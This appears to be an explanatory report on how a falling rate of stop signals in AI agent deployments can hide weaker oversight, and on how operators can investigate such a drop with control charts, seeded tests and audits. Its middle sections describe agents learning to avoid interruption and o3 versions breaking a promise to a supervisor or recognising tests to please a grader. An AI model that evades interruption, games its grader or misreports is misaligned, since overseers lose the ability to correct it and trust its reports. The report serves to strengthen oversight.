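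Major injuries, however, had fallen only from 98 to 84. A real improvement in safety should have reduced both kinds of injury, whereas underreporting would mainly reduce the count of less serious ones, because a strained back is much easier to hide than a broken leg. RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, estimated in its *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) that the two main divisions had failed to report 500 to 600 lost-time injuries over the five years, or 37% to 42% of the true total.

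That estimate assumes about three lost-time injuries for every major one. Construction firms reported only about two, which would roughly halve the estimate, although they probably under-reported as well. Stronger evidence comes from mid-2010, when Network Rail explained the reporting rules to its staff and contractors again. Over the next 24 weeks they recorded 82 lost-time injuries, up from 32 in the same weeks of the previous year, while total minor injuries fell slightly, from 835 to 801. The work is very unlikely to have become two and a half times as dangerous. In terms of the identity, s had fallen and then recovered, with little change in p.

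RSSB put most of the under-reporting down to pressure and fear. Section managers had to travel to London to discuss each reportable accident in their team with a director, and widely circulated lists showed how many days each manager had gone without one. Contractors worried about losing work if they exceeded their target, and workers on zero-hours contracts worried that nobody would hire them again. RSSB found no evidence that directors had told anyone to hide injuries, and did not think bonuses were a significant cause.

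The timing supports this explanation. Network Rail began monitoring contractors' accident rates in 2004/05, and the division that relied mostly on contractors had a suspiciously low share of lost-time injuries the following year. The maintenance division, which mostly used Network Rail's own staff, got its league tables in 2007, and its under-reporting was widespread from 2008/09.

The review recommended that Network Rail keep measuring the accident rates but stop using them as targets, remove them from bonus schemes and have independent people audit the data. According to the review, the combination of targets and company culture caused the problem, and a company that treated a missed target as a chance to learn could use one safely. Outside scrutiny mattered because the regulator had pointed out the odd ratio in 2008 and 2009, though only its 2010 warning led to an investigation.

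The same could happen with AI agents. If a manager demands an explanation every time a developer halts an agent, the developer may let it finish and quietly repair the damage afterwards. Ranking teams by how rarely they interrupt their agents would add to the pressure.

### Rewards and fear

GAO's *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit office, estimated that 22% of American manufacturers offered rewards for low injury counts. Among manufacturers that did contract work, the share was 38% for those whose clients had asked for their injury rate before signing and 13% for the rest. BP's refinery in Texas City tied bonuses to low injury rates. After an explosion there killed 15 workers in 2005, an independent panel found that workers had feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions.

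Many experts told GAO that rewarding low injury counts discourages reporting, but GAO found only two studies that had tested how safety incentives affect reporting, and neither found an effect. Both relied on workers' own impressions of how much people reported, so they are weak evidence either way. One of them looked at programmes that reward safe behaviour, not low injury counts.

The evidence on fear is somewhat better. A study of a large retail chain found signs that drug tests after accidents discouraged staff from reporting minor, easily hidden injuries. The Massachusetts Nurses Association reports that in an earlier GAO survey of 1,187 occupational health practitioners, 67% had seen workers fear discipline for reporting an injury, and 46% said this fear affected the accuracy of employers' records. Removing bonuses may therefore achieve little if people still expect trouble for speaking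 up, as they did at Ford's Dearborn plant.

### Prompts that never appear

A rate can also fall because users get tired of prompts and turn them off. In Claude Code, a user can write an allow-rule, which gives the agent standing permission for a class of commands. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands in June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or start other programs. In addition, 25% of interactive sessions started with all prompts bypassed.

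Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 400 of them trigger a prompt, and the user rejects 3% of the prompts. The user then writes a rule that removes 300 of the prompts.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Prompts | 400 | 100 |
| Rejections | 12 | 3 |
| Rejections per prompt | 3% | 3% |
| Rejections per action | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Both s and f have fallen, because the user now reviews a quarter as many actions and cannot reject an action, rightly or wrongly, without seeing it. Yet the rate per prompt is unchanged, and the rate per action has fallen, which could be misread as a great improvement in the agent. The loss of safety may be small if the user was approving nearly everything anyway, as Anthropic's paid testers did, but neither rate shows how large it is.

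Switching modes can push the rate the other way. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow-rules broad enough to permit almost anything and sends the commands they covered to the guard. A team that switches to auto mode may therefore start to see blocks on commands that used to run unchecked. The rules apply again once the user leaves auto mode.

The best defence against a misleading rate is to publish the full denominator: how many actions the agent took, how many a person or a guard reviewed, and how many ran under a standing rule. Claude Code's logs already record approvals by a user separately from approvals by a rule.

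### Customers who give up

Companies often judge a customer service bot by its deflection rate, the share of enquiries that never reach a person. *When 'Escalate to Human' Becomes the Queue*, an essay on the personal blog tianpan.co, warns that the rate can count customers as successes when they gave up, as Salesforce's figures may have done. In the invented example below, a company makes the option to speak to a person harder to find.

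| Out of 100 customers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bot solves the problem | 60 | 60 |
| Customer gives up | 10 | 25 |
| Customer reaches a person | 30 | 15 |
| Deflection rate | 70% | 85% |

The bot is no better, and 40 customers still need a person, but the share of them who reach one (s) has halved from 75% to 37.5%. A vendor paid for deflection would earn more as a result.

A dispute at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia shows how a bot's figures can look good while conditions in the call centre get worse. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. In August it reversed the decision and told Information Age that it had been wrong to consider the jobs unnecessary. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reported that the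 bank had conceded that calls had risen. Managers were resorting to overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

The bank's figure of 2,000 may have been correct. The bot could have dealt with that many calls while demand grew by more, or customers it failed to help could have rung again. Checking this would require the total number of calls and the number of repeat callers. The Finance Sector Union, which represents the staff, says in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that it took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal because the bank refused to be open about call volumes. The union was not neutral, since it wanted to save its members' jobs, but those members could see how busy the phones were, and the bank's reversal supports their account.

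The US Social Security Administration's phone line is a less clear-cut case. The agency reported an average wait of 15.9 minutes. According to KFGO, the agency's inspector general found that callers who stayed on the line waited an average of 59 minutes, while those who asked for a callback waited 111 minutes but were counted as waiting zero. If the reported average covers only these two groups, about 73% of callers chose a callback, and the true average wait to speak to someone was about 97 minutes.

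The published average wait falls whenever more callers choose a callback, even if nobody reaches staff any sooner. Service may still have improved, since most people would rather wait for a callback than stay on hold. The Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) stressed that the audit had found the agency's figures accurate, and they were accurate under the agency's own definition.

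The agency's automated phone system handled 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls in September 2025, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. The agency calls the system a big success, but users told KFF Health News that it gave canned, unrelated answers. The number of calls a bot handles does not measure how many callers got what they needed.

Outsiders helped expose the gap in the waiting times. Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff called the line in June 2025 and waited an average of an hour and 45 minutes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). The agency's average for that month was 13.3 minutes. A company buying a support bot could protect itself by having someone other than the vendor ask a sample of customers whether their problem was solved.

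### Relabelling and padding

People can lower a rate by recording events as something else, without preventing any of them. Walter Cardin was the safety manager for the Shaw Group, a contractor at three American nuclear sites. *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Tennessee, 2013) reports that Cardin failed to record more than 80 injuries properly, including broken bones and torn ligaments, and lied about how some of them happened. The false rates earned the company over $2.5 million in safety bonuses. The company later paid back twice that amount, and a judge sentenced Cardin to six and a half years in prison.

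Honest confusion can have the same effect. Some Network Rail managers did not realise that an injury could still count as lost-time if the worker returned on light duties. Companies testing self-driving cars differed in which takeovers they called disengagements. In each case, the measured s falls because the count includes fewer of the real problems, even if people respond to them as before.

Escalations are easy to relabel because they happen for different reasons. tianpan.co's *Escalation Rate Is the Eval Signal Your Offline Tests Missed* distinguishes handoffs required by company rules, handoffs because the agent could not do the job, safety refusals, and customers who abandon the agent and contact a person another way. Suppose 100 chats include 12 required handoffs, 10 failures, 3 refusals and 5 customers who leave and phone. The escalation rate is 10% if a vendor counts only the agent's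 failures, 25% if it counts every handoff, and 30% if it also traces the customers who phoned. A buyer should set the definition in advance and ask for a separate figure for each category.

A minimum escalation rate creates the opposite temptation, to pad the count with trivial escalations. In the earlier example of 10,000 turns, where weaker detection cut the signal rate from 5.9% to 3.95%, the operator could restore the rate by adding 195 needless stops, which would raise f from 2% to about 4%. The agent would still miss 295 problems, and the extra stops could even reduce safety by tiring the reviewers.

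Padding can be unintentional. The first tianpan.co essay argues that if a wrong answer counts against an agent but a handoff doesn't, retraining and prompt changes will gradually favour handing off anything ambiguous. It offers no data for this, but such scoring does create that incentive.

The essay's remedy is to check whether the escalation in each closed case was necessary. An escalation counts as necessary if the person did something the agent was not allowed to do, or used information the agent did not have. This test would expose most padding in customer service, but it is too strict for risky actions. An agent is right to ask before deleting a database, even if the person just says yes.

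### Agents that learn to avoid being stopped

Trinh and colleagues found that training can make an agent better at asking. However, rewarding an agent for finishing without help could have the opposite effect. Both s and f would then fall, and the agent would seem more capable because it interrupted people less.

An agent might also learn to avoid interruptions that nobody meant as a penalty. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it earns nothing. Trying to fetch a box therefore earns 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor job more important.

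Orseau and Armstrong showed that the risk of such a bias depends on the learning algorithm. They compared two standard ones, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both estimate how much reward each action will eventually lead to, and revise the estimate after every step. They move it towards different values:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best next action)
- Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

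Here γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose a corridor leads to a room where the agent's best action earns 10 points, but half the time a supervisor forces the agent to stop there and it earns 0. Ignoring γ, the value of entering the room is 10 under Q-learning and 5 under Sarsa. If a detour around the supervisor is worth 8, an agent using Sarsa will learn to take it, while one using Q-learning will keep going through the room.

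Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning eventually learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, while ordinary Sarsa may not. Sarsa does too if it is modified to learn from the action it would have chosen itself instead of the one the supervisor forced on it. These proofs assume a finite set of situations that the agent never stops exploring, so interruptions cannot be certain while it is still learning.

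The interruption must also work by overriding the agent's choice of action. If the agent experiences a shutdown as a consequence of its own action, as the robot does in the rain, Q-learning can acquire the bias too. Developers can't safely solve the problem by deleting interrupted runs from the training data either. Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce another bias. For instance, a coding agent trained only on uninterrupted sessions would see few examples of tasks where people usually step in.

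The paper leaves open whether some algorithms, such as policy-search methods, can be fixed this easily. These methods adjust an agent's behaviour directly towards whatever has earned more reward, and developers commonly use methods of this kind to train language models. So although the result shows that an agent can learn to avoid interruptions even when its designers have chosen the right reward for the task, it doesn't show whether today's agents do.

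### Siding with the grader

More recent evidence comes from language models. During training, an automatic grader scores a model's outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether models do what they think the grader will score highly when someone else wants the opposite. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run that included no safety training.

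They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy might read that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leaders preferred double ones, while the other read the reverse. If the two copies then wrote code differently, the direction of the difference showed whose preference they followed.

Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other parties, the results changed much less during training. The trend was therefore specific to the grader, and later versions were not simply more responsive to the documents. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests, but the results were mixed in the other two.

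Another experiment came closer to testing escalation. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its task only with that tool. The honest alternative was to report that it could not finish, which would be a stop signal. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
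|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

Højmark and colleagues did not measure how often models ask for help, and these versions lacked the safety training that released models get, so the effect on escalation is an inference. If a model comes to believe that its grader penalises questions, further training of this kind could make it ask fewer, including necessary ones. The opposite is also plausible, because the late version was the more honest of the two when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A grader that rewarded escalation might therefore lead to more of it, whether or not it was needed.

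Developers can reduce both risks by keeping the escalation rate out of the reward and scoring whether each question was needed, as Trinh and colleagues did. A separate team should also measure escalation on tasks that the developers never use for training. Even that may not be enough, because Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised such a test and chose the answer they predicted its graders would prefer.

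## How to investigate a sudden drop

Suppose a company's agents have long produced stop signals in 5.9% of turns, and one day the rate is 3.95%. The earlier table of 10,000 turns showed that better agents and worse oversight could each produce this same drop. Before looking for a cause, the operator should check whether the drop is larger than the rate's normal day-to-day variation.

### Ordinary variation

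A control chart plots a measurement over time, with a centre line at its usual value and a limit on either side. Walter Shewhart developed it at Bell Labs in the 1920s to help factories separate ordinary variation from changes that have a specific cause. For a proportion, such as the share of turns with a stop signal, University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* puts the limits at

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

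where p is the base rate and n is the number of turns that day. The square root is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the daily rate typically strays from p by chance.

| Turns that day | Standard deviation | Lower limit | Upper limit | Is 3.95% outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.53 points | 4.3% | 7.5% | Yes |
| 200 | 1.67 points | 0.9% | 10.9% | No |

A day at 3.95% is unlikely to be due to chance with 2,000 turns, but it is unremarkable with 200. If the small company's rate had fallen to 3.95% for good, though, a single day would drop below its lower limit only about once a year, so the company would need a more sensitive test. It could pool ten days to get 2,000 turns, or look for a long run of days on one side of the centre line. *Closing the Fluid Gap*, a report on a hospital improvement project, treats eight points in a row as a sign of real change. Any particular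 eight days have about a 1 in 256 chance of all falling below the line by luck.

A daily chart with limits of three standard deviations produces about one false alarm per year, so an operator with 20 charts, for different teams and kinds of stop, should expect one every two or three weeks.

The value of n has to be the count for that day, because a quiet Sunday needs wider limits than a Monday. *The I′-chart* gives a healthcare example in which an apparent change disappeared once the chart accounted for the smaller amount of data in that period.

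### Turns from the same user

The formula assumes that turns are independent, but real turns come in clusters, because some users interrupt far more than others and one confusing task can produce a dozen questions. Suppose a normal day has 2,000 turns and 118 stop signals, and one user accounts for 100 of the turns and 40 of the signals. If she takes a day off, the rate falls to 4.1%, below the lower limit, even though neither the agent nor the other users' vigilance has changed.

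Clustering makes the daily rate vary more than the formula predicts, so the limits need to be wider. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* compared 41 hospitals and found that the variance between them was about 4.4 times what chance would produce. Several hospitals looked like outliers under the ordinary limits, but only two did after a correction.

A common correction is the Laney chart, which *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* describes. For each past day, the operator calculates how many standard deviations the rate was from the centre line. The operator then takes the average size of the change in that number from one day to the next and divides it by 1.128. If turns are independent, the result is close to 1. If it is 1.7, the limits should be 1.7 times as far from the centre line. For 2,000 turns, they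 become 3.2% and 8.6%, and the day at 3.95% is back inside them. Without this correction, an operator may spend weeks investigating ordinary variation, such as a drop caused by someone's holiday.

### Slow declines

The operator also has to choose which past days define the base rate. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated a group of agents that learned from each other and charted how their answers changed over time. When the chart's limits were fixed at the start, it raised repeated alarms about ordinary learning, and these mostly stopped when the limits moved with the most recent 200 steps. The chart with moving limits also detected an agent that turned bad over 10 steps. When the agent took 800 steps to turn bad, the limits moved with it and the chart raised few alarms, even though the other agents' accuracy suffered. Helm and colleagues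 suspect that every monitor faces this trade-off between tolerating ordinary change and detecting slow harm, but they have not proved it.

Their chart did not track stop signals, but the arithmetic is similar. If a signal rate falls from 5.9% to 3.95% over six months, each day is about 0.17 percentage points below the average of the previous 30 days, well within the 1.6 points that the limits for 2,000 turns allow. A moving baseline would therefore miss the kind of slow habituation that may explain the rising approval rates in open-source code review.

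An operator can keep two charts, one with a moving baseline to catch sudden changes and one with a fixed baseline from a period when seeded tests showed that detection was good. The second chart will also raise alarms when the agent improves, but a few unnecessary investigations are an acceptable tradeoff.

### What else could have changed

*The UK Out of Hospital Cardiac Arrest Outcome (OHCAO) project* describes a pyramid of explanations for alarming rates in healthcare. Investigators start at the bottom with the data, then check the mix of patients, the organisation's structure, the process of care and, last, the individual practitioner. The data come first because inconsistent records cause most of the unusual variation. For agents, the equivalent order would be the logs, the mix of tasks and users, the product's settings, the review process and only then a particular reviewer.

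Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, show how to investigate a change in a ratio. The mortality ratio is the number of deaths divided by the number expected from the patients' characteristics, times 100. At a pair of hospitals in Shropshire it rose from 99 to 118 in a year, and most of the increase came from one of the two. When they plotted actual and expected deaths separately, they found that expected deaths had fallen while actual deaths had barely changed.

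At least part of the rise was probably due to a change in record-keeping. Staff were recording fewer secondary diagnoses for each patient, so the patients looked healthier on paper than they were. Their average age was much the same and they were staying in hospital longer, so they probably hadn't become healthier. A separate review of patients' notes had found no significant concerns about care.

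A signal rate can mislead in the same way. If a company starts running 1,000 unattended jobs a night and counts each as a turn, its 118 daily stop signals go from 5.9% of turns to 3.9%. Plotting signals and turns separately would show within minutes that only the number of turns had changed.

The table lists the main explanations for a drop. More than one may apply at once.

| Possible change | What the data would show |
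|---|---|
| The agent causes fewer problems | An audit of turns without a stop finds fewer missed problems, and detection in seeded tests holds steady |
| Tasks are easier | The rate is unchanged within each type of task |
| More users are new | The rate is unchanged among long-standing users |
| The model is different | The drop starts on the release date, and the old model still stops more often on the same tasks |
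| A default setting is different | One kind of stop falls as another rises, and teams that kept the old setting see no drop |
| The definition is different | The drop disappears when the operator recounts both periods with one rule |
| Logging is broken | A deliberate test stop never reaches the dashboard |
| Reviewers are tired | Review times shrink, and people catch fewer seeded problems, especially late in a shift |
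| The agent has stopped asking | Only questions and escalations fall, and the agent guesses more often on test tasks with a missing fact |

The shape of the drop is a clue to its cause. A new model, default or definition usually causes a step on a known date, while fatigue and growing experience tend to cause a slope. A staged release makes a step look more like a slope, because users switch on different days.

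Logs can change without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, the documentation for Claude Code's logs, explains that versions before 2.1.216 recorded some technical failures of permission requests as user rejections. Newer versions record them as automatic decisions. A company that upgraded would have seen fewer user rejections in its logs even if its users' behavior hadn't changed.

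Claude Code exports running totals, such as the number of sessions, separately from individual events, such as refusals. If the event export fails for a third of users while the totals keep arriving, the number of refusals per session appears to fall by a third. Refusals also arrive as part of a successful response, according to Anthropic, so a dashboard that counts only errors will miss them.

To test whether easier tasks explain a drop, the operator can apply the current rate for each type of task to the old mix. Suppose agents stop in 9.9% of turns on complex tasks and 1.9% on simple ones. With half the turns on each, the overall rate is 5.9%. If complex tasks then fall to a quarter of turns and neither rate changes, the overall rate drops to 3.9%. Applying the current rates to the old half-and-half mix gives 5.9% again, so the change in mix explains the whole drop.

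This adjustment does not always matter. *Case-mix and the use of control charts in monitoring mortality rates* examined deaths after heart bypass surgery in New York State and found that charts of each hospital over time showed mostly the same changes whether or not they were adjusted for how ill the patients were. But the work a company gives its agents can change much faster than a hospital's mix of patients, and a single new project can be enough to change it.

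### Seeded tests and audits

None of these checks can show whether problems halved or detection fell. To find out, the operator has to measure what the stop signals missed, either by running seeded tests or by inspecting turns that nobody stopped.

A seeded test has to match the kind of stop being investigated. To test people who answer permission prompts, an operator can swap the text of a prompt, as in the trial with 1,053 testers. To test whether an agent still asks questions, the operator can give it a task with an essential fact missing. The operator should also confirm that a rejection stops the action, because a review can record a rejection without preventing the action (Jarmak, 2026, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*).

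In an audit, someone looks carefully for problems in a random sample of turns that had no stop signal. The table shows what both checks should find in the earlier example.

| | Caught in 200 seeded tests | Missed problems in 1,000 audited turns | Share of stops with a real problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drop | 160 | 11 | 68% |
| Problems halved | 160 | 5 | 51% |
| Detection fell to 0.41 | 82 | 31 | 52% |
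| False alarms vanished | 160 | 10 | 100% |

The seeded tests easily separate the two worrying possibilities. If detection held at 0.80, people and guards would almost always catch between 149 and 171 of the 200 seeds. If it fell to 0.41, they would catch between 68 and 96. Even 20 seeds would be enough to detect a drop this large. If an operator took 13 or more catches to mean that detection had held, and fewer to mean that it had fallen, they would be wrong only about 3% of the time in either case. With one seed per 100 turns, a company with 2,000 turns a day could finish this smaller test in a day. A smaller drop would take much longer to detect. For example, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would require roughly 300 seeds before it and 300 after.

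The audit also distinguishes the two cases, since chance would rarely push an expected 5 missed problems above 10 or an expected 31 below 20. It is less useful for confirming an improvement, because the difference between 11 missed problems and 5 could easily be luck. The operator would need to audit about 4,200 turns from each period to detect that difference reliably.

Reading the stops and combining the results with the audit gives a second estimate of the detection rate that does not depend on planted problems. If 205 of the stops concerned a real problem and the audit implies that another 295 problems went unnoticed, the detection rate was 205/500, or 41%.

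### When the checks mislead

A seeded problem may not look like a real one. If the seeded commands are crude, such as one that deletes every file on a computer, reviewers may catch most of them and still miss a subtle error in a refund calculation. Anthropic similarly warns against treating its guard's miss rate on artificial test attacks as its miss rate on real traffic, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

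Comparing the two checks can expose unrealistic seeds. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the seeds, but the audit finds that they miss about 295 real problems in every 10,000 turns. If they also caught 80% of real problems, those 295 would be the missed fifth of 1,475, and reviewers would have caught the other 1,180. But there were only 395 stops in total, so reviewers must be much worse at catching real problems than planted ones.

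Seeds can also change what they measure. Reviewers who find out about the tests may become more careful, or start treating real dangers as tests. A model may recognise an artificial task and behave better than usual. Keeping seeds rare and varied helps, but results then take longer.

Audits, by contrast, examine real problems, but auditors may miss some of them. If auditors in the example notice only half of the missed problems, they will estimate the detection rate at 58% instead of 41%. An operator can slip seeded problems into the audit to measure how many the auditors catch. Auditors will also miss harm that shows up only later or outside the logs, such as an email that offends a customer.

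Audits are also slow. Reviewing 1,000 turns at five minutes each takes 83 hours. A small random sample may contain very few defects. In an example from Jarmak, 2% of items are defective, so a sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

The operator can sample more heavily where problems are likely, then correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,605 turns without a stop involved a risky action, such as deleting data, and that these contain 80% of the missed problems. Auditing 250 of them would turn up about 10 missed problems if problems had halved and about 59 if detection had fallen. This difference is much clearer than it would be in a random sample of 1,000 turns, which would take four times as much work to audit. The operator still has to audit some of the other turns, because some problems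 may come from actions that nobody thought were risky.

### Fewer interventions at Anthropic

Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Over the same period, Claude's success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled. Anthropic concluded that its staff were giving Claude more autonomy and getting better results while needing to step in less often.

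The success rate makes this better evidence than a falling count alone, such as Toyota's drop from 1,000 to 700 cord pulls. If staff had stopped paying attention, there would be no obvious reason for more of the hardest tasks to succeed. Most plausibly, the agent improved and caused fewer problems.

But people could also have become less watchful at the same time. Suppose, for simplicity, that every intervention corrected a mistake, and that in August the agent made 9 mistakes per session and the staff corrected 60% of them, or 5.4. If the agent made 5.5 mistakes per session in December and the staff still corrected 60%, there would be 3.3 interventions, and uncorrected mistakes would have fallen from 3.6 to 2.2 per session. If it made 8.25 mistakes and the staff corrected 40%, there would also be 3.3 interventions, but uncorrected mistakes would have risen to about 5. A higher success rate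 does not rule out this second case, because a task can succeed despite a mistake, for example if the code works but exposes a password.

Anthropic had Claude sort the sessions into four levels of complexity and judge whether each task succeeded. The doubling applies only to the most complex level, whereas the average number of interventions seems to cover all sessions. Anthropic did not report the success rates themselves, so the doubling could be from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%. Nor did it report:

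- how many sessions or people the averages covered
- whether the mix of tasks or the length of sessions had changed
- what counted as an intervention
- how many problems nobody noticed

The definition matters because Anthropic's figure of 5.4 per session is almost ten times the interruptions per session in the open-source developers' logs. Anthropic probably counted more than interruptions, or its staff had much longer sessions.

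A change in the mix of users and tasks could explain the drop. In the same study, Anthropic found that the longest turns got shorter after mid-January 2026. It suggested that the number of users had doubled and that people back from their holidays had moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. It did not discuss whether anything similar had affected its staff's interventions in the autumn. Comparing the same people doing similar tasks in both months, and auditing a few hundred sessions from each, would show much more clearly whether oversight had held up.

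### The change of default in August 2026

On 14 August 2026, auto mode replaced manual approval as Claude Code's default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had pinned a different default kept it, and auto mode remained optional at first for customers on the Enterprise plan and those using Claude through other cloud companies.

Rates from before and after the change measure different things, even if both are labelled "interventions". The invented figures below show how much the two rates can differ for the same 1,000 actions. In this example, the guard blocks 1% of the actions it reviews, about the share OpenAI reports for its own guard, and a series of blocks leads to a few permission prompts.

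| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a person reviews | 400 | 5 |
| Rejections by a person | 12 | 1 |
| Actions the guard reviews | 0 | 400 |
| Blocks by the guard | 0 | 4 |
| Rejections per prompt | 3% | 20% |
| All stops per action | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Neither the agent nor the people have changed, although stops per action have fallen by more than half and rejections per prompt have risen nearly sevenfold. The few remaining prompts appear only after the guard has blocked several actions, so a larger share of them deserve a "no". Someone looking only at the rates could mistake the fall in stops for a better agent or a careless team, and the rise in rejections for a worse agent or a more careful team.

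Safety may still have improved or worsened, because people and the guard do not catch the same problems. A company can measure how the switch changed its own detection rate only by running seeded tests in both modes, including both the kinds of problems people tend to catch and the kinds the guard tends to catch.

If a company's chart spans the change, the company should draw a line at the date and start a new baseline for each kind of stop. It may need several lines because the default may have changed on different dates for different apps and teams. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans. For terminal and VS Code sessions, the built-in default depends on the software version, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, so some teams may have switched when they upgraded to version 2.1.283. Claude Code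 logs an event when the permission mode changes during a session, but a session that starts in auto mode may never produce one, so the operator should record each session's starting mode and software version.

Teams that kept manual approval are a useful comparison. If their rate also fell in August, the new default cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison is imperfect because a team that chooses to keep approving every action is probably more cautious than most.

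### An order of steps

*Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on managing autonomous AI systems, recommends control charts with calibrated alarms and explicit rules for what happens when an alarm goes off. It helps to agree on those rules before a drop occurs, since the people who run the agents may prefer to believe that the drop is good news. The checks that take the least effort should come first, except where a mistake would be hard to undo.

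1. Require a person's approval for irreversible actions, such as payments and deletions, until the investigation is over. If reviewers may be tired, give this job to someone fresh.
2. Compare the rate with control limits for that day's number of turns, widened for clustering. If it is inside them, pool a week or two of data before going further.
3. Trigger a stop on purpose and check that it appears in the log. Then recount a sample from before and after the drop with the same definition.
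4. Plot stops and turns separately, and split the stops into refusals, questions, escalations, guard blocks, rejected prompts and interruptions.
5. Mark the date of every new model, prompt, default setting and software version on the chart, and look for a team that did not get the change.
6. Recalculate the rate with the old mix of tasks and users.
7. Run at least 20 seeded tests of each kind of stop that fell. Start these on the first day if the agent handles anything dangerous, without waiting for the earlier steps.
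8. Audit turns that nobody stopped, with extra weight on risky actions, and compare the result with the seeded tests.
9. If detection has fallen, fix the cause, for example by cutting needless prompts, adding reviewers or going back to the previous model. Then repeat the seeded tests.
10. Adopt the lower rate as the new base rate only once the tests show that detection has held or recovered.
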